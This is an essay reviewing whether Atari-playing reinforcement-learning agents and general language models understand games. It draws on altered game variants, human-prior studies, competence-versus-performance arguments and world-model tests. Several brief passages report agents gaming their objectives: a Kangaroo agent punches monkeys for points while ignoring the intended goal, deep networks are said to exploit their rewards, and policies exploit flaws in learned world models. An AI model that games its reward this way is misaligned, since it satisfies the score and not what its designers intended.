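Blüml and colleagues draw this conclusion most openly, inferring from the losses on simplified games that deep agents fail to learn "meaningful, correctly aligned policies". They accept that a loss on a harder variant wouldn't show this, since the agent might only be bad at adapting, so they chose simplifications to make step 3 hold. Gary Marcus had made a similar argument from the moved paddle in Breakout. Witty and colleagues are more cautious. They warn against the temptation to credit such agents with a deep understanding of their environments, but conclude only that their Amidar results cast doubt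 on how far DQN learns general representations.

The answer depends largely on what "understanding" means. Blüml and colleagues write about intelligence instead, which they define in a footnote as the ability to adapt to simplifications that people handle easily and deep agents fail on. Under that definition, it follows almost directly from the scores that the agents lack intelligence, but this conclusion adds little to the scores themselves. Their stronger claim, that agents pick "the right actions for the wrong reasons", is about how agents decide, which scores alone can't establish.

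### Two cues that always agree

Training on a single game may give an agent no way to learn which of two cues matters. Suppose a Pong agent receives the ball's height b and the opponent's height o, and moves its paddle to

target = w · b + (1 − w) · o

where training sets the weight w somewhere between 0 and 1. An agent with w = 1 follows the ball, and one with w = 0 follows the opponent. If the opponent is always level with the ball in training, then o = b and

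target = w · b + (1 − w) · b = b

for every value of w. All these agents play identically and collect the same reward, so no amount of training on this game can favour one of them.

If the opponent stops at height 100 and the ball arrives at height 40, the centre of the agent's paddle ends up (1 − w) × 60 pixels from the ball. The paddle extends 8 pixels to either side of its centre, so the agent returns the ball only if w is at least 0.87.

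w then depends on the learner, not the game. A simple learner might start with no weight on either height and correct its errors by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. If the signals are equally strong, the two heights end up with equal influence and the paddle is 30 pixels off. If the opponent's signal is twice as strong, perhaps because a paddle is bigger than a ball, the opponent's height ends up with 80% of the influence and the paddle is 48 pixels off. In the real game the two heights do differ, but usually by less than half a paddle, so an agent gains little by telling them apart.

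One reply is that people choose the right cue, since they played slightly better against the motionless opponent than against the normal one. But normal Pong doesn't show people which cue is right either, so they must have known the difference before they played. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) cites research suggesting that two-month-old infants already expect objects not to act on one another at a distance. A player with that expectation will follow the ball, because only the ball touches the player's own paddle.

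*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a parallel in image recognition. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because texture and shape normally go together in their training photographs. Networks trained on pictures whose texture didn't match the category learned to use shape instead. Similarly, PPO agents played well against the motionless opponent after training against it.

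I think the objection shows that the failure in Pong is poor evidence against the learning algorithm, because any learner without a helpful bias could end up the same way. But I don't think it shows that the agent understood Pong. An agent that follows the opponent is wrong about what makes the ball come back, even if nothing in its training could have corrected it.

### What people bring to a new game

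If people choose the right cue because of earlier experience, comparing them with an agent that has only played one game seems unfair. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on such experience by having them play versions of a game in which it didn't help.

They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, while leaving its structure and shortest route unchanged. For each version they recruited 120 people, who knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys. These are the averages:

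| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangers drawn as treats, key and door as dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space drawn to resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

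In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. So many people gave up on the last version that the researchers more than doubled the pay. Many players said they could solve it only by memorising it. Without familiar cues, people resorted to memorisation, which is what critics fault Atari agents for doing.

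Dubey and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference to its performance. The agent did need nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolutional networks have that one assumption built in. Its steady performance under the other changes doesn't show that it is robust, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders for those changes to disrupt. It needed about 4 million actions to solve the unaltered small game, compared with about 3,000 for people.

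Experience can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people assumed a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

Because each person played only one version, the study measures how quickly people learn a new game, not how well they transfer what they learned to an altered one. An experiment closer to the Atari ones would let people master the fully disguised game and then change it slightly. I expect many of them would do badly, since many who played that version in the study said they had memorised it. If they did, people's resilience in Atari variants would depend heavily on recognising familiar objects, such as a ball.

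Lake and colleagues accept that people have a head start and use it in their argument. Their example is Frostbite, where DQN trained for 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as a professional player had practised, and reached less than 10% of the professional's score. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play, then played the game themselves. Within 20 minutes, both had beaten the professional's average of 4,335 points, scoring 7,810 and 6,710. Later versions of DQN came close to the professional's level but still needed hundreds of hours of training.

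"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" lists goals that a person playing Frostbite could adopt on the spot, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, getting as near as possible to 300 points without going over, or touching every ice floe exactly once. It predicts that changing the goal, or even just the colours, would ruin DQN's performance. The paper offered this as a thought experiment and did not test it. The HackAtari results later supported its general point about inflexibility, because most agents' performance collapses when the ice in Frostbite is moved.

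Changing the goal is a harsher test than changing the game, because DQN has no input for a new goal. If the new goal were to score as little as possible, choosing the action with the lowest value wouldn't achieve it. Each value Q(s, a) assumes the best possible play after action a, so the lowest value marks the worst single move before a recovery, not the first step of a plan to keep the score low.

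One reviewer of the paper objected that DQN and people are solving different tasks, since a person comes to Frostbite after years of solving related problems. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines meant to learn like people should face the tasks that people face. That is a good answer for someone who wants to build such machines, but accepting the objection also means that comparing DQN with people can't show what is wrong with DQN's learning rule, because nobody has tried that rule in a system with a person's prior experience.

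### Knowledge that an agent fails to show

Step 4 assumes that an agent with a skill will use it. Firestone's article discusses cases where this assumption fails. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). Infants, for example, know something about gravity, but their poor hand control hides it. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet when psychologists show them a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface.

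Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or choose a different task for each. In one experiment, he and a colleague showed people odd patterns that networks confidently label as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle. People normally see only meaningless shapes in these patterns, but when they had to choose from the networks' list of labels, they tended to pick the same label as the networks.

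The human study of Atari variants could use the second method by scoring only each person's first life on the variant, without telling them about the change beforehand. People would then have almost as little chance to learn as the agents.

A task suited to the machine would keep the altered game but restore its familiar look. Gamrian and Goldberg did this by translating altered Breakout screens back into the original style, and their A3C agent recovered its full score without retraining. In that case, the agent had the skill but couldn't use it when the screen looked different.

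Other failures persist even with this kind of help. Agents that received exact object positions instead of images still lost almost every point to the motionless opponent in Pong. Firestone allows for such cases. In his example, nine image networks learned other relations easily but stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. He found no difference in limits or task that could explain this, so he counts it as a deep difference between the networks and people.

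The distinction between competence and performance is harder to apply to an Atari network than to an infant. An infant's knowledge of gravity is separate from its control of its hands, but a network's early layers affect everything it does. A list of objects in which every car has zero speed is also unfamiliar input, so even the failures of object-based agents might count as problems of performance. I would say an agent had the skill if changing only its input restores good play without retraining.

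The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring animals and machines against an inflated picture of human ability. In one example from animal research, psychologists tested children on a familiar adult's lap but tested chimpanzees with strangers, through Plexiglas.

Ms. Pac-Man may be an example of this bias in the Atari literature. People also scored lower in the altered maze, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned a safe route that didn't work in the new layout. They count this sort of memorisation as a shortcut in an agent, yet they don't conclude that the people failed to understand the game. However, people's scores fell much less than the agents' did, so the bias can't explain the whole difference.

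Buckner also distrusts phrases like "real learning", because critics can tighten the criteria each time a machine meets them. They can do the same with "understanding the game". An agent that punches monkeys in Kangaroo has learned how to score points but ignores the goal in the manual, and we can't tell from the scores which of these matters.

Still, Buckner does not defend Atari agents against the two complaints relevant to altered games, that their strategies transfer badly and that they can't tell causes from correlations. He expressly sets both aside and calls them open empirical questions. The complaints he answers are that deep networks need too much data, fall for adversarial images, are impossible to interpret and exploit their rewards.

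### Variants that change the best way to play

Step 3 fails for some variants because the best strategy in the default game is no longer the best. In the Bank Heist variant with the pursuing police cars, each successful robbery is also worth more points. In a River Raid variant, the player can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles and earns points by dodging the rest. In either game, an agent could follow an ideal default strategy perfectly and still lose points.

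One control would be a player that is as good as possible at the default game but doesn't know about the change. In a rebuilt game, a researcher could write such a player by hand and run it on the variant. If its score fell as far as the agent's, the variant would reveal little about the agent's understanding. Human players are a poor substitute because they notice the change and adjust. That ability is valuable but separate from understanding the default game, and Blüml and colleagues also distinguish failing to adapt from failing to learn the right reasons.

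This objection applies to only some of the evidence. Meeting the ball is the right thing to do in Pong whether or not the opponent moves, and a red paddle in Breakout works like the usual one. Filling in one segment in Amidar hardly changes the best route. Step 4 concerns what the agent understood, and someone who understands Amidar can play on a board with one segment already filled in. This holds even if the agent never needed to handle such a board, which no player could reach in a normal game.

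### Understanding in degrees

The five steps treat understanding as something an agent either has or lacks, but most of the results fall in between. The same Rainbow-IQN agent kept most of its Breakout score when it could steer the ball, but only a third when the paddle was narrower. In Freeway, an agent that had scored almost nothing on a variant recovered after brief fine-tuning, so its network evidently contained something useful.

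An experiment in *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea of degrees more concrete. A language model wrote short programs to play Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, and revised them after seeing how they played. The researchers then altered the game in eight ways, such as by changing gravity or the width of the gaps. Under four of the changes, all three final programs survived to the time limit without further revision.

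When a program failed, the researchers kept its structure and refitted only its numbers. This restored full survival in three of five cases and helped in the other two. It was not enough when gravity pulled upwards, because that game needs a program with a different structure. A wrong number in a program seems to show a smaller gap in understanding than a wrong structure does.

A neural network doesn't separate structure from numbers so neatly, but fast fine-tuning suggests a similar distinction. The reply to this objection is that if an agent needs millions of further steps to use its knowledge, that knowledge doesn't help it when the game first changes.

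### Training a new player inside the agent's own model

A test published in July 2026 checks for missing understanding without altering the game. It uses agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what the screen will show after each action. These agents cycle through playing the real game, improving the model, and training their policy (the part that chooses actions) on play the model generates.

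Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five such agents on Pong and then froze their world models. Inside each frozen model they trained a new policy from scratch with the agent's own learning method. Finally, they ran both policies in real Pong:

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
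| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five agents were strong players, but each of their models produced a player that lost heavily. The fifth, DreamerV3, is less informative because it was weak to begin with. The models generated convincing pictures when the agents' own policies controlled the play. When the researchers let an unrelated PPO agent take control, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and in one model the paddle didn't respond properly to the controls. So the models seem to have been accurate mainly for the kind of play their own agents produced.

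Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model may only need to supply extra practice close to the agent's current way of playing, while fresh real play keeps correcting it, rather than be a reliable simulator. To test this, they froze the models at various stages and kept training the policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, and TWISTER showed a weaker effect. Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results showed no steady trend.

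A separate experiment penalised the models more heavily for errors in the part of the picture around the ball. New policies trained in these models scored between 6 and 12 points higher for four of the five designs, though even the best averaged only −1. The ordinary models had apparently given too little weight to the ball, which is small but decides every point.

This work adds a case in which an agent scores high without a good grasp of the game, even though the game is unaltered. The final test is ordinary Pong, so an unfamiliar picture or a change in the best strategy can't explain the result. The gap also appeared in other games. Lu and colleagues tested four agents this way across 26 Atari games, and the new policies scored lower than the original ones in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent.

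However, this is a severe test. A new policy starts by acting at random, which leads to situations the model may have rarely seen, and it can learn to exploit any error in the model. One serious flaw could ruin the policy even if the model were accurate about nearly everything else. Each agent also had only one training run. Most importantly, the experiment tests the world model, while the original policy may still follow the ball well. DQN and PPO have no world model, so the results can't show what those agents understood.

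### Results that would separate the explanations

The objections predict different results, so experiments can help to decide between them:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The picture stays familiar and the best play stays the same, but the agent's moves follow a cue that no longer works | The agent learned the wrong cue |
| The agent recovers when researchers restore a familiar picture without retraining it | The agent had the skill but couldn't show it |
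| The same algorithm succeeds after training in which the two cues disagree | The original training couldn't teach the difference |
| An ideal player of the default game, unaware of the change, loses as much as the agent | The variant requires a different strategy |
| The loss grows with the size of the change, and a little practice repairs it | The agent understood the game in part |

More than one row can apply to the same failure. PPO's defeat by the motionless opponent fits the third row, because PPO agents beat that opponent when trained against it. It probably fits the first row too, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm that. The Space Invaders shields fit the first half of the last row, since moving them by three pixels hurt the agents' performance far more than moving them by one.

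Two recent proposals would make such comparisons easier. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends changing one thing at a time: first the layout or appearance while keeping the rules, then the controls while keeping the task, and then the permitted actions or the goal while keeping the picture. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares AI models with people as they learn new games, recommends games that contradict an earlier rule, for instance by making a safe object deadly. A player could understand the first version perfectly and still be slow to notice the change, so such games would help separate understanding from adaptation.

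### General models on altered Atari games

Most of the agents in this debate are small networks, each trained on a single game. Their failures are weak evidence about the large general models of 2026, which were trained on text about games, can follow written rules, and do well on interactive games that are new to them. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of such games, the best models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

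Atari games differ in that much of their difficulty comes from tracking fast movement. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 20 Atari games, giving them written rules and pausing the game while they chose their next moves. PPO agents trained on a single game still ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where such agents were available. The general models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than those with the best ARC-AGI-3 scores.

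The general models mostly had trouble with motion. Their accuracy ranged from 61% to 100% on simple questions about what a frame showed, but from 47% to 74% on questions about which way something was moving. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a car as still being to the chicken's right when it had already passed to the left. A general model can therefore identify what a game is about but fail to keep up with it. The small agents have nearly the opposite problem, since they can keep up with a game without having learned what matters in it.

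Firestone's distinction is therefore useful here too, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies it to language models. In Breakout, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could get stuck after losing a ball because it didn't recognise that it had to serve the next one. Telling it in text that it had lost a life helped it continue.

There seems to be no informative test of a general model on altered Atari games. Piriyakulkij and colleagues came closest, but the language model that chose the actions in their test did no better than random play even in the normal games, so the altered games couldn't reveal a loss of skill. *AtariBench* includes no altered games, and Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics only in Flappy Bird. *AI GameStore* (2026) describes new variants that two students proposed for 30 other games, but the researchers didn't test models on them.

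The programs that Ahmed and colleagues obtained for Atari would be good candidates for such a test, because anyone can read how they decide. In Pong, the language model's program at first moved the paddle to the ball's current height and often arrived too late. The model then changed the target to

target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed

and made the paddle stop closer to it. The score rose from −8 to 18 in the next game. The opponent's position doesn't appear in this formula, so a motionless opponent shouldn't mislead the program. Running it on the HackAtari version of Pong would show whether that is right.
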